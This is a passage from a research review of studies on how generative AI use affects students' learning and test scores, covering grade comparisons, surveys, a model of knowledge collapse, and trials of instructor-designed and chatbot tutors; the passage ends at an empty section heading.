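On unproctored tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain both this rise and the fall on proctored tests. But the rise may show only that students use AI when unsupervised, which they could do whatever caused the proctored fall. If the pandemic had set students back more in word problems than in graph problems, their proctored scores on word problems would have fallen even if AI had not affected learning, and cheating would have hidden the fall on unproctored tests.

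The weakest assumption is therefore that scores on the two kinds of problem would have kept moving together without ChatGPT. They did so before its release, but the proctored records start only in mid-2020, during the pandemic. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study times in a different group of students from those who took the placement test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth did an internship there.

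The comparison will also become less useful as AI improves. Newer models can read graphs, and agents can operate a web browser, so students can increasingly have AI do both kinds of problem. If AI lowered scores on both equally, the comparison would show no effect.

### Higher grades at an Israeli university

Universities also grade some work done at home and some done under supervision. *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) used this difference to study about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. In courses the paper calls AI-compatible, presentations and work done at home counted for at least 40 percent of the grade. In AI-incompatible courses they counted for at most 10 percent, and the grade came mostly from in-class exams and lab work.

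Grades in AI-compatible courses rose relative to those in AI-incompatible courses, by about 1 point out of 100 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and about 1.5 points in the second. Lower grades rose the most, and fewer students failed.

This comparison assumes that, without ChatGPT, grades in both sets of courses would have followed the same path. They did so in the years before ChatGPT, but the AI-compatible courses were about half the size of the others and already gave higher grades. When the researchers matched courses that were more alike, the gain in the second year shrank to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

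Higher grades for work done at home are a gain in assisted performance. To test for an effect on learning, Hausman and colleagues compared students who entered the university before ChatGPT's release, and took their first-year AI-compatible courses without AI, with students who entered after it and took those courses with AI. In their second year, the students with AI experience got grades about 0.9 points higher in AI-compatible courses. In AI-incompatible courses, their grades were about 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

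The researchers conclude that AI undermines the basic skills students need when they work without it, but their result is too uncertain to show this. The result also depends heavily on how they adjusted for differences between courses, since the apparent loss was more than 9 points without any adjustment.

### No visible effect on American test results

In *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026), the economist Nick Huntington-Klein looked for an effect on regional test scores across the United States. Nobody has a record of which students use ChatGPT, so he relied on the summer drop in Google searches for "chatgpt". In 2023 and 2024, these searches were more than 50 percent higher on average during the school year than in summer. He assumed that schoolwork made up more of ChatGPT use in places where searches fell more in summer.

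He then compared results from 75 kinds of high-school test, including state exams. He mainly compared places with more and less educational use in the same year, so this isn't difference-in-differences. He adjusted for each state's usual results and for changes that affected the whole country.

He found almost no relationship. He estimates that in a place where the school-year increase was 50 percentage points larger, the share of students meeting the standard would be about 0.2 percentage points higher in both math and English. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for math runs from 0.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher. A few results for particular grades and subjects were statistically significant, but they were small and weren't all in the same direction.

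Huntington-Klein also checked whether places where students used ChatGPT more were recovering from the pandemic at a different rate. If they were, ChatGPT should also have appeared to affect elementary school children, who probably seldom used it, but he found no such effect.

The main weakness is that the summer dip measures what share of an area's ChatGPT use is educational, not how much its students use it. A town where adults rarely use ChatGPT could have a big dip even if few of its students use it. College students also contribute to the dip, but they don't take high-school tests. Errors like these usually pull an estimate toward zero.

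The dip disappeared in 2025, probably because personal use of ChatGPT had grown so much that schoolwork no longer stood out, rather than because students had stopped using it for school. The method therefore can't show what has happened since 2024.

Huntington-Klein says he had expected AI to do harm. He suggests that good and bad uses may cancel out, that use may not have differed enough between places to affect average scores, or that students may study properly when a test matters. He found no large effect near the top or bottom of the score range, which counts against the idea that AI helped one end and hurt the other. But gains and losses could still cancel out among students with similar scores.

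### PISA 2025

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). In 2025 it asked students about AI for the first time. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* (2026) reports that about one student in five in OECD countries uses AI for schoolwork almost daily.

In most countries, students who used chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks scored lower in science than those who didn't. But on average across OECD countries, students who used AI weekly for general help with learning scored about the same as those who never did. Frequent users whose schools had taught them to judge the quality of information from AI scored slightly higher than students who rarely or never used AI. Students from richer families were more likely to get such lessons, which may explain some of these frequent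 users' higher scores.

These gaps don't show how AI affects learning, because a one-time survey like PISA can't separate the effect of AI from differences between students who use it and those who don't.

Adjusting for family background can change such gaps a lot. Students at schools that lacked digital resources scored 13 points lower in science than others, but only 2 points lower once the OECD accounted for students' and schools' backgrounds. Even after this adjustment, students from similar families can differ in how good they are at science or how hard they work.

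Changes in average scores over time can't show whether AI impairs learning either. Average math and reading scores in OECD countries fell sharply between the 2018 and 2022 tests, but AI can't have caused that fall because almost all students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out. American results for 2023 and 2024 were also lower than those of earlier cohorts, but this was true even of third-graders.

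If scores had been falling by 5 points every few years and then fell by 8, only the extra 3 points would need a new explanation, and AI would be one of several candidates. For example, students in 2025 reported spending 11 percent less time on homework than students in 2022. AI could have saved them that time, but they also reported less support from their families, and slightly more truancy than in 2018.

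### Why the results differ

| Study | Students | Latest results | What the researchers compared | Difference in results without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese secondary schools | June 2025 | Students who started using AI and students who never did | −0.84 SD in math |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | New American college students | End of 2025 | Word problems and graph problems | About −0.16 SD |
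| Hausman and colleagues | Israeli university | 2024 | Students who entered before and after ChatGPT | −0.5 points out of 100, possibly chance |
| Huntington-Klein | American high schools | 2024 | Places with more and less educational use of ChatGPT | About zero |
| OECD | 15-year-olds in many countries | 2025 | Users and non-users at one time | Lower or about equal, depending on the use |

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging over different groups. Strömberg and colleagues estimated the loss among students who used AI, whereas Huntington-Klein compared whole regions, where many students may have used it little or not at all. Suppose 39 percent of students in each of two neighboring regions would normally pass a math test, but the share who delegate their homework to AI is 10 percentage points higher in one region. If each of those extra students lost 0.2 SD, about as much as the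 GPT Base students in Turkey, that region's pass rate would be only about 0.7 percentage points lower. A study using summer search traffic could easily miss a difference that small.

The period studied matters for the same reason. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024, when most students hadn't started using it, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025. Huntington-Klein's main results stop in 2024, but American students took up AI early. He cites a survey in which about 80 percent of high-school students reported using it by early 2025. The period therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

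Another difference is how much AI each student used. In China, the loss was 5 percent for students who asked a chatbot one question a week and 30 percent for those who gave it all their homework, though both groups count as users. Similarly, in the ALEKS results, study time fell most in the age groups that work with the least supervision. An average over light and heavy users depends on the share of each, so two studies can disagree even if AI has the same effect on similar students in both.

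These differences can't easily account for a loss as large as the Chinese one. In the example of the two regions, if each extra student who delegated lost 0.84 SD, the pass rate would be about 2.6 points lower, which would be easier to detect. The ALEKS estimate includes students who didn't use AI, so the loss among those who did could be larger than 0.16 SD. But even if only half of the students relied on AI and accounted for the whole decline, they would have lost about 0.3 SD each. A loss of 0.2 or 0.3 SD among students who delegate a lot would fit the American results and the more careful experiments. It would be large enough to matter to those students but hard to detect in a national average.

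## Why good individual habits do not by themselves change the average

A group's average depends on how many people use AI in each way, as well as on how well each way works. The three kinds of user in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment make a useful example. Of the people offered the assistant, 61 percent mainly asked for answers, 27 percent asked for hints and 12 percent ignored it, and these groups later solved 65, 76 and 89 percent of the final problems alone. Multiplying each share by its result and adding up gives the average for the whole AI group:

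0.61 × 0.65 + 0.27 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71

The control group averaged 0.77. Suppose good advice persuades some answer-seekers to ask for hints instead, and they then do as well as the people who asked for hints in the experiment.

| Answer-seekers who switch to hints | Average of the AI group |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.9% |
| One in ten | 71.5% |
| Half | 74.2% |
| All | 77.6% |

Each person who switches gains 11 percentage points, but if only one in ten switches, the average rises by less than one point. If they all switch, the group does about as well as people who never had AI. Helping the careful users improve further would also raise the average only slightly. If everyone who asked for hints solved another 5 percent of the problems, it would rise by 1.4 points.

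This calculation assumes that asking for answers caused the lower scores, although selection may explain some of the gap. If the type of use accounts for half of the 11 points, the average would rise to only 74 percent even if every answer-seeker stopped asking for answers.

### The 5 percent problem

Schools had a similar problem with educational software before chatbots. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt collected studies of four online math programs that reported gains of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations for students who used the programs as recommended. Khan Academy, which had the largest gain, recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and only 4.7 percent of students did that much. Holt says the shares for the other programs are similarly low.

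If the remaining 95 percent gained nothing, Khan Academy's average effect would be

0.047 × 0.26 ≈ 0.01 SD,

which is too small to notice in a school's results. Holt compares this to a drug that 95 out of 100 patients don't take as prescribed.

Even the 0.26 may be too high. Hilary Yamtich, a teacher who ran her own study, told Holt that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Holt suggests that the 5 percent might have learned just as much by practicing with pencil and paper.

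Low use also has causes other than students' motivation. A Harvard study of another program, DreamBox, found that differences in use came more from teachers and schools than from students' preferences. Korbey (2025) reports that many teachers have too little class time for math practice of any kind. The software can also discourage students. Holt describes one program that offered videos explaining difficult concepts but took points off for watching them, so few students did.

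Advice about AI may have the same weakness as these programs. People who look for advice on learning with a chatbot, and then follow it, probably wanted to learn already, though the evidence from math software supports this only indirectly. Giving the advice to everyone may not solve the problem. In one experiment mentioned earlier, written advice changed how students used ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores.

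Benjamin Riley's essay *the 50 percent problem*, named after Holt's, describes the opposite situation. Schools struggled to get students to use math programs, but students took up AI without encouragement. His figure of half of all students is somewhat too high, as explained earlier. Students who ignore a math program miss out on a gain, while students who have AI do their homework may end up worse off than if they had never used it. Suppose that 5 percent of students gain 0.26 SD from AI, 50 percent lose 0.2 SD, and the rest are unaffected. The average effect is then a loss of about 0.09 SD, even though the successful students gain as much as Khan Academy's did.

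Riley also checked how many of the Chinese students in Strömberg and colleagues' study were successful users of this kind. The Economist had written that AI can make learning more productive for people who use it "intelligently". Riley thinks the magazine based this on a graph in which the AI users who spent longest on homework had very high exam scores, so he asked Strömberg how many students that was. Only 20 students had spent 75 minutes on homework after they started using AI, each in just one month. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, nobody spent that long, and only four spent more than 65 minutes. Results from so few students are very weak evidence of what AI could do for the other 27,000.

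### Why people keep delegating

People might not change their habits partly because delegating can feel like learning. The students in Turkey who copied answers from a chatbot didn't notice that they were learning less, and a committee at MIT (2026) warns that getting the right answer from a chatbot can create an "illusion of learning". High homework marks could strengthen that illusion. But the Chinese students also took closed-book exams every month and should have realized from their results that something was wrong, yet most of those who had used AI for several months were still rushing through their homework.

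Many students delegate work to AI even though they know it is bad for their learning. In *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it* (2026), Fu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 23 students at a large public university in the United States. Most knew that relying on AI could harm them, and many had set themselves limits but often broke them under pressure. One student described uploading homework they still didn't understand to ChatGPT ten minutes before the deadline, and talked about trading learning "for a good grade".

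AI can also create some of this pressure. One student in the interviews would leave a reading until about an hour before a midnight deadline, knowing that AI could summarize it. A student who starts that late has little choice but to delegate the reading.

MIT students similarly told the committee that they were most tempted to hand over their thinking when they feared missing a deadline. Route Fifty's *University students feel 'anxious, confused and distrustful' about AI in the classroom* (2025) describes focus groups in which students also mentioned using AI when they were short of time. These accounts come from small numbers of volunteers, so they can't show how common each reason is, but they fit the larger Middlebury survey, in which students said they delegated mainly to save time.

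Homework grades make delegating to AI more attractive because they usually reward the finished work, not what the student learned from it. For example, the Chinese students who used AI got higher homework scores in less time.

Competition can make this worse. Imagine a class in which the teacher grades homework relative to other students' work. One student values what she would learn by doing the homework herself at 8 points, including the help it would give her in the exam. Delegating would give her homework an advantage worth 12 points over classmates who do their own. If everyone delegates, nobody has an advantage. With these invented numbers, the outcomes for her are:

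| | Classmates do their own work | Classmates delegate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She does her own work | 8 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| She delegates | 12 | 0 |

She is better off delegating no matter what her classmates do. The same is true for each of them, so everyone delegates and gets 0, although they would all get 8 if they all did their own work. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Advice that persuades her to value learning at 10 points instead of 8 won't change her choice. A student who values learning at more than 12 will do her own work without the advice.

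Some evidence suggests that students feel this pressure. Riley says students often tell him they don't want to lose out to classmates who get better grades by using AI. He calls the result "a cognitive race to the bottom". Higher Ed Dive reports that the MIT committee advised against limiting the number of top grades because a limit would increase the temptation to rely on AI. The pressure can also come from the job market. Jacob Shelley, a health law professor quoted in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026), says his students expect AI to replace many of them and feel they must use it or be left behind. None of these sources measures how much competition increases delegation. Where teachers don't grade students against each other, classmates' choices should matter less, although delegating can still raise a student's own mark.

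*An immediate danger from AI*, a professor's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the less sympathetic explanation that many students may not value learning much and would rather get the credential and spend their time on something else. The professor admits that academics may be unusual in liking to think and write for themselves. It is hard to tell from students' behavior whether they don't care about learning or are giving in to temptation. Their willingness to accept rules that removed the temptation would be a clue. The students Fu and colleagues interviewed recommended more in-person quizzes and exams, which suggests that at least some of them would accept such rules.

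The design of chatbots probably matters too. Liu and colleagues point out that current AI systems give instant, complete answers and almost never refuse except for safety reasons. A student who wants only a hint has to ask for one each time, even when she is tired. GPT Tutor, which was instructed not to give full solutions, avoided the harm in Turkey, but that experiment didn't show what happens when students can get the answer from another chatbot.

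For this reason, some people object to making each student responsible for using AI well. Futurism reports on an essay by Jeff Sharlet, who teaches at Dartmouth College. Several students had written to him about the moral confusion of attending a college that promotes AI and tells them not to cheat, but makes cheating very easy. Sharlet compares this to the way oil companies promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", which shifted responsibility onto individuals.

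### Can social norms change the average?

The strongest counterargument is that many students could change their habits at once, without being advised to, if they came to look down on delegating to AI. *The Students Who Won't Use AI*, a 2026 blog post about teaching, describes reporting by The Chronicle of Higher Education on students who treat using AI in class as a "character test" and discourage it with jokes, disapproving looks and anonymous posts mocking "AI slop". The post also cites a Gallup-Lumina survey of nearly 4,000 college students, in which 13 percent had never used AI for coursework and another 19 percent used it infrequently.

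In the imaginary class, disapproval alone could change what the student does. Suppose the embarrassment of delegating takes away 5 points. If her classmates do their own work, she now gets 7 for delegating and 8 for working. If they delegate, she gets −5 for delegating and −4 for working. She is better off doing the work in both cases, even though she values learning no more than before.

This depends on her classmates finding out and holding themselves to the same standard. Fu and colleagues found that "AI shame" was widespread on campus but often made students hide their use. Students may also judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. Futurism reports that Dartmouth students looked down on friends who had AI do all their work, while saying that they "only" used it to summarize or do research.

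Second, her classmates have to disapprove of delegating. If they all delegate too, there may be nobody to embarrass her, and she is again better off delegating. A class could therefore settle into everyone working or everyone delegating, and stay there. Fu and colleagues found that students' immediate social groups set their own norms, which often overrode official policy. Norms can also push people toward using AI. In *Many students in China are choosing to learn AI*, Rogelberg (2025) describes a study of nearly 1,500 university students in which the most common motive for using AI tools was guilt or shame about not fitting in.

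Students' beliefs about each other's AI use also matter. In a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates described by The Hechinger Report, 60 percent said they used AI, but 90 percent thought the average student did. They may have been hiding their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. If they were overestimating it, they may have felt pressure to keep up.

Colleges once faced a similar problem with drinking. They worried that warnings about binge drinking made it seem normal, so many began to publicize figures showing that most students drank in moderation. Some public health officials say that fewer students then reported drinking heavily. The same approach might work for AI, but only where most students do their own work. A norm against any use of AI could also discourage students from using it as a tutor.

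### Private help and shared knowledge

So far, this report has treated the average as the combined result of AI's separate effects on each person. But people also learn from each other, so one person's use of AI might affect what others can learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect.

The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case. People need both, and they can't use what they know about a case without the general knowledge to interpret it. When people work on their own problems, they learn about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who solves a rare bug gets a working program, and if she explains the solution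 on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, many other programmers benefit.

AI in this model gives people advice about their own case. The advice is good, so they sensibly put less effort into working things out, but they also contribute less to what everyone knows. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

next stock = 1 / (s + 1 / (stock + new contributions))

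Here s is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. If s is 0.25 and people contribute 2 units each period, the stock stays at 2, since 1 / (0.25 + 1/4) = 2. If AI cuts contributions to 1 unit, the stock gradually falls to about 1.6.

General knowledge may then fall further, because having less of it makes working on one's own case less rewarding, so people make even less effort. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, a stock that has fallen far enough keeps falling until nothing is left. If AI's advice is also accurate enough, this happens however much people knew at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this complete loss "knowledge collapse".

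The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain the stock with the effort people choose when the stock is nearly zero. The effort needed is then proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort chosen is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as the stock falls, the effort chosen shrinks faster than the effort needed. An elasticity of 4 is a very strong reaction, since a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third.

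In the model, more accurate AI therefore improves people's decisions now but reduces what everyone will know later. Beyond a certain accuracy, the second effect matters more for people's welfare. Better sharing of what people learn always improves welfare.

In their model, Acemoglu and colleagues treat each person's contribution to general knowledge as infinitely small, so someone who keeps working things out for herself has no measurable effect on the total. She also gets no reward for the benefit to others, so she has no reason to take it into account.

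### How realistic is knowledge collapse?

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and they didn't measure how elastic effort is. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the most important unknown and expect it to vary a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect, so they may keep making an effort even when AI could make it unnecessary. People whose effort nobody checks may reduce it much more readily.

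The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions there fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Anyone can read the questions and answers on Stack Overflow, unlike private conversations with a chatbot. But some of the same reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as companies' internal websites. The study also doesn't show that programmers as a whole now know less.

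Another objection is that AI can itself produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI could also make it easier for people to share what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor write up a difficult case for publication.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in two extensions of their model. In the first, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in each period. The stock of general knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI instead contributed more as it improved, the stock could grow even while people made less effort. In the second extension, more accurate AI also gets better at pooling what people learn, and general knowledge still declines as long as this improvement isn't too fast. The prediction therefore depends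 on which of AI's abilities grows faster, and the model can't determine that.

The model also leaves out people with unusually good habits. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that it assumes everyone in a generation is identical and that generations don't overlap. So it has no minority who enjoy working things out, and no older people to pass on what they know.

Such a minority of people with good habits could prevent a complete collapse, but not a large loss. In the numerical example, suppose a tenth of people keep contributing as before whatever happens, and everyone else stops. Contributions fall from 2 units to 0.2, but the stock settles at 0.8, which is 40 percent of its original level. The stock falls by less than contributions do because a smaller stock loses proportionally less as the world changes.

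### Would a skilled minority be enough?

Hédoin argues in *The New Cognitive Aristocracy* that people who predict the end of thinking pay too much attention to the average. Even if most people read and write less, some will keep or improve these skills, perhaps with AI's help. The skills may become more valuable as they become rarer, because someone still has to correct AI's mistakes and supply it with new ideas. This minority could become so productive that everyone else ends up richer and healthier.

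This argument works well for knowledge that people can share. A small number of researchers can develop a vaccine that protects millions of people who couldn't explain how it works. The argument is less convincing for everyday judgment. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can evict her needs to notice for herself if the answer doesn't fit her lease, because an expert somewhere else won't be checking it.

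A society also needs a way to produce its skilled minority. If children start delegating work to AI before they find out what they are good at, some who would have become experts may never do so. This is a guess, since nobody has yet followed children who grew up with chatbots into their careers.

Hédoin expects the minority to dominate everyone else politically, economically and culturally. He finds this more worrying than economic inequality because it affects people's ability to run their own lives. He leaves open whether greater wealth could make up for that, which is a question of values.

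Good habits can still benefit the people who have them, whatever happens to the average. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one person's gain of 11 percentage points from switching to hints would have been substantial for that person, but would have raised the average of their 308-person group by only about 0.04 points.

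## Changes to tools, courses and exams that affect everyone

One student's better habits have little effect on the class average, but an instructor can change the tools, assignments or exam for everyone at once. To test such a change fairly, researchers have to include the whole class in the results, even students who barely use a new tool.

### Tools that instructors design for their own classes

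Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, ran a test of this kind with 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The courses taught applied subjects such as statistics, optimization and data analysis. Each instructor wrote a plan for using AI in the course. A homework assistant built around the course materials qualified, but letting students use ChatGPT for homework did not. Li and colleagues grouped similar classes and randomly assigned 29 to use their tools at once and 21 to wait at least a term. All the instructors got the same training and technical help.

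Students in the waiting classes could still use ordinary chatbots on their own. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding a course's own tool when students can already use AI, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Of 30 classes with AI tools, 25 had AI assistants that explained course material or answered questions about deadlines, 19 had AI coaches that asked guiding questions, and 18 had AI tutors for practice and exam preparation. One instructor noticed students uploading a written business case to a chatbot and asking it a few questions, and replaced the written case with an AI-based one that felt more like real consulting. Some students said the new case took longer but they liked it better.

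Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams, mostly on paper, that students took without AI. They compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes, then compared these changes between the two groups (difference-in-differences).

| Outcome | Individual students (margin of error) | Class averages (margin of error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam scores | +0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) | +0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) |
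| Engagement, such as attendance | −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 SD (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction in course evaluations | −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 SD (−0.29 to 0.10) |

The class averages are the better guide to exam scores because they include every student. In classes with AI tools, the researchers could use individual scores only from students who consented, about 79 percent in an average class, while in the other classes they had everyone's scores. If weaker students were less likely to consent, the figure of 0.32 is too high.

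A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to half an SD. The result is less precise than you would expect with 7,200 students, because the researchers randomly assigned whole classes, and the exam analysis covers only 44 terms of teaching.

There would have been 67, but Li and colleagues excluded about a third of them:

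| Reason for exclusion | Terms of teaching | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students could have used AI in the exam | 10 | 869 |
| Major change to the course or its exams | 6 | 972 |
| Change of instructor | 4 | 383 |
| Instructor hardly used the planned tool | 2 | 186 |
| Mistake in the random assignment | 1 | 22 |

The researchers had not planned the first of these exclusions when they registered the trial. It is reasonable, because an exam taken with AI measures assisted performance, but excluding classes after random assignment can make the groups less alike. For example, if instructors whose tools were failing were more likely to rework their courses, the remaining classes would make the tools look more effective than they were. Excluding the two classes that hardly used their tools seems to have made little difference, because analyses that included them gave similar results.

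Many of the researchers also taught the classes and designed the tools. They knew which classes had AI, so they may have taught those classes with more energy or set exam questions closer to what the tools had covered. Instructors had to choose their measures before they knew which group they were in, so they couldn't pick the most favorable ones afterward. But some students praised the tools for offering questions like those they expected in the exam, so part of the gain may come from practice for that exam.

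Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' freedom to design tools for their own students. The trial didn't test that explanation, since no class received a tool that someone else had designed. Li and colleagues contrast their result with a randomized university trial by Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, which they say found a negative effect from an AI tutor built into courses. But in Sierra Leone, students using a tutoring feature designed by Google gained about as much as the students in Li and colleagues' trial.

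The average rose even though many students barely used the tools. In 13 of 25 interviews, instructors described uneven use, and one said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". Another found that students ignored voluntary tools unless using them earned bonus points or was required, so the instructor began giving credit for using two of them.

These tools also take up instructors' time. One instructor dropped a planned tool because there wasn't time to make it accurate enough. Another gave up on a chatbot that kept answering discussion questions despite several rewrites of its instructions. About a quarter of instructors noticed changes in how students got help from people, such as fewer office-hour visits.

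### Chatbot sessions with a teacher in the room

Students are less likely to ignore a tool when a teacher is watching. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school English program at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The students, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt from the teacher, designed to make the chatbot act as a tutor rather than just give answers. Teachers then walked around the room and kept students on task.

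The researchers chose participants at random from the students who signed up. Those offered a place attended 72 percent of sessions on average. They scored about 0.23 SD higher than the control group in English on an end-of-program test, and 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam. The regular exam result is more convincing because that exam covered the whole year's material, much of which the program hadn't taught. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank, which had published the study, and reproduced all its results, which confirms the calculations but not the study's design.

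The trial measured the effect of the whole program, which included up to 18 extra hours of English and a teacher's attention. Students might also have improved if they had spent those hours with a teacher and a textbook.

Only 52 percent of eligible students signed up. Their earlier exam results weren't consistently better than other students', but they may have been keener. If the school gave every volunteer a place and nobody else gained anything, the average for the whole year group would rise by about half as much:

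0.52 × 0.21 ≈ 0.11 SD

De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of the program would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. They assume that each extra day would help as much as the first ones did. They also base the estimate on how much more students learned if they attended more often, and conscientious students probably attended more.

The researchers calculate that the program was very cheap for what it achieved, but they had chosen schools that already had computer labs. Students gained more if they came from better-off families or already had good marks, so a program like this could raise the average while widening the gap between students.

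### When students open a different chatbot

At home, a student who gets only a hint from a tool like GPT Tutor can ask another chatbot for the answer. ChatGPT has had a study mode since 2025 that guides students with questions and hints, but they can turn it off at any time and ask for the answer.

Students don't always accept the guidance a chatbot offers. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,490 tutoring chats. An AI model scored how far students followed the tutor's guidance, from −1 (the student ignored it and set the direction) to +1 (the student followed it). Two people who checked a sample agreed with 79 percent of the scores.

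| Setting | Tutor | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School math | Human | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy math, selected good examples | Chatbot | 0.68 |
| English writing at university | Chatbot | 0.36 |
| Science and engineering at university | Chatbot | 0.30 |

These students differed in age and subject, so the table can't show how much the type of tutor matters. But Neagu and colleagues point out that students risk seeming rude or incapable if they brush off a person's question, and have no such worry with a chatbot. They also argue that ignoring guidance isn't always bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and another may ignore the chatbot's question because she has a better one.

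Some students look for help outside the tutor they are assigned. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave each of 132 beginning programmers one of four chatbots, all of which withheld complete solutions. Fifteen percent said they had also used another chatbot, mostly because the assigned one didn't help enough. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who never used the assigned chatbot.

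One of the four chatbots could see the student's code but would only ask guiding questions. Students found it the least helpful for completing the tasks. When using it, they were also the most likely to turn to another chatbot (7 of 30 did) and the least likely to show afterward that they fully understood a bug they had fixed. The last two differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a more demanding tutor teaches more.

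Teachers and students often want different kinds of help from AI tools. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 62 percent of educators preferred indirect help, while 68 percent of students preferred direct help. But in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026), students reflecting on their own learning said that AI would help them learn if it guided them, though nearly all described the AI they had encountered as replacing their work. Students can want guidance in general and still want a direct answer at a particular moment.

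What students turn to instead also matters. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes students' frustration with a chatbot that answered their questions with more questions, which one student called "broken". When students stopped asking it for answers, they often talked to classmates or worked the problem out themselves. They might have learned less if they had turned to ChatGPT.

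Some developers have tried restricting how students use the tutor. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a programming tutor that limits daily use and requires well-formed questions. Within two to three weeks, students went from making vague requests to breaking problems into parts. This change doesn't show what they could do without the tutor. Students who reach the daily limit can also still open another chatbot.

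AI agents make it even easier to avoid the work. Lixiang Yan, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, found that an agent could do all the assignments in his online course, answer the questions and join the discussions, according to *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* on a *Nature* feature. Some of his students also preferred ChatGPT to tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning, because those tools took longer. The report doesn't specify how many students preferred ChatGPT or whether any used an agent to complete the course.

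Students may still choose a tool that makes them work if it offers something they can't easily get elsewhere. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial said that students used their own AI for weekly assignments because it was good enough, but used the course's practice-exam tool extensively. All the classes in the exam analysis had supervised exams, so students had a reason to practice. The same tools might have less effect in a course where most of the grade comes from homework.

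### Teaching students to use AI well

AI literacy courses teach students how AI works, how to check its answers and when to rely on it. They would leave students free to use any tool and still be useful when a student switches to a new one. But the evidence that they improve learning is weak, and written advice alone didn't raise exam scores in the experiment mentioned earlier.

*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a more thorough approach in a semester-long statistics course. Students had to think about a problem alone, then discuss it with ChatGPT, then report what had changed in their thinking. They submitted their chat records with their homework and earned marks for using the chatbot well. By the end, they had improved in statistics and rated their AI literacy higher, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking hadn't changed. Students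 mostly used ChatGPT to confirm their work rather than to discuss it.

Only 14 students took part, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in critical thinking. It also had no comparison group, and students usually know more statistics after a statistics course, with or without AI.

Knowing how to check AI's answers may not protect students who ask for them too early. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 students in AI-related courses. Those who often consulted AI before thinking for themselves reported more harm from it, and this link was stronger among students who said they checked its answers carefully. The survey can't establish cause, and careful students may notice the harm more.

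Teaching students a way of reasoning, as the Bocconi exercise did, may work better than teaching them about AI. But even a successful course takes time away from the subject they came to learn.

### Exams without AI

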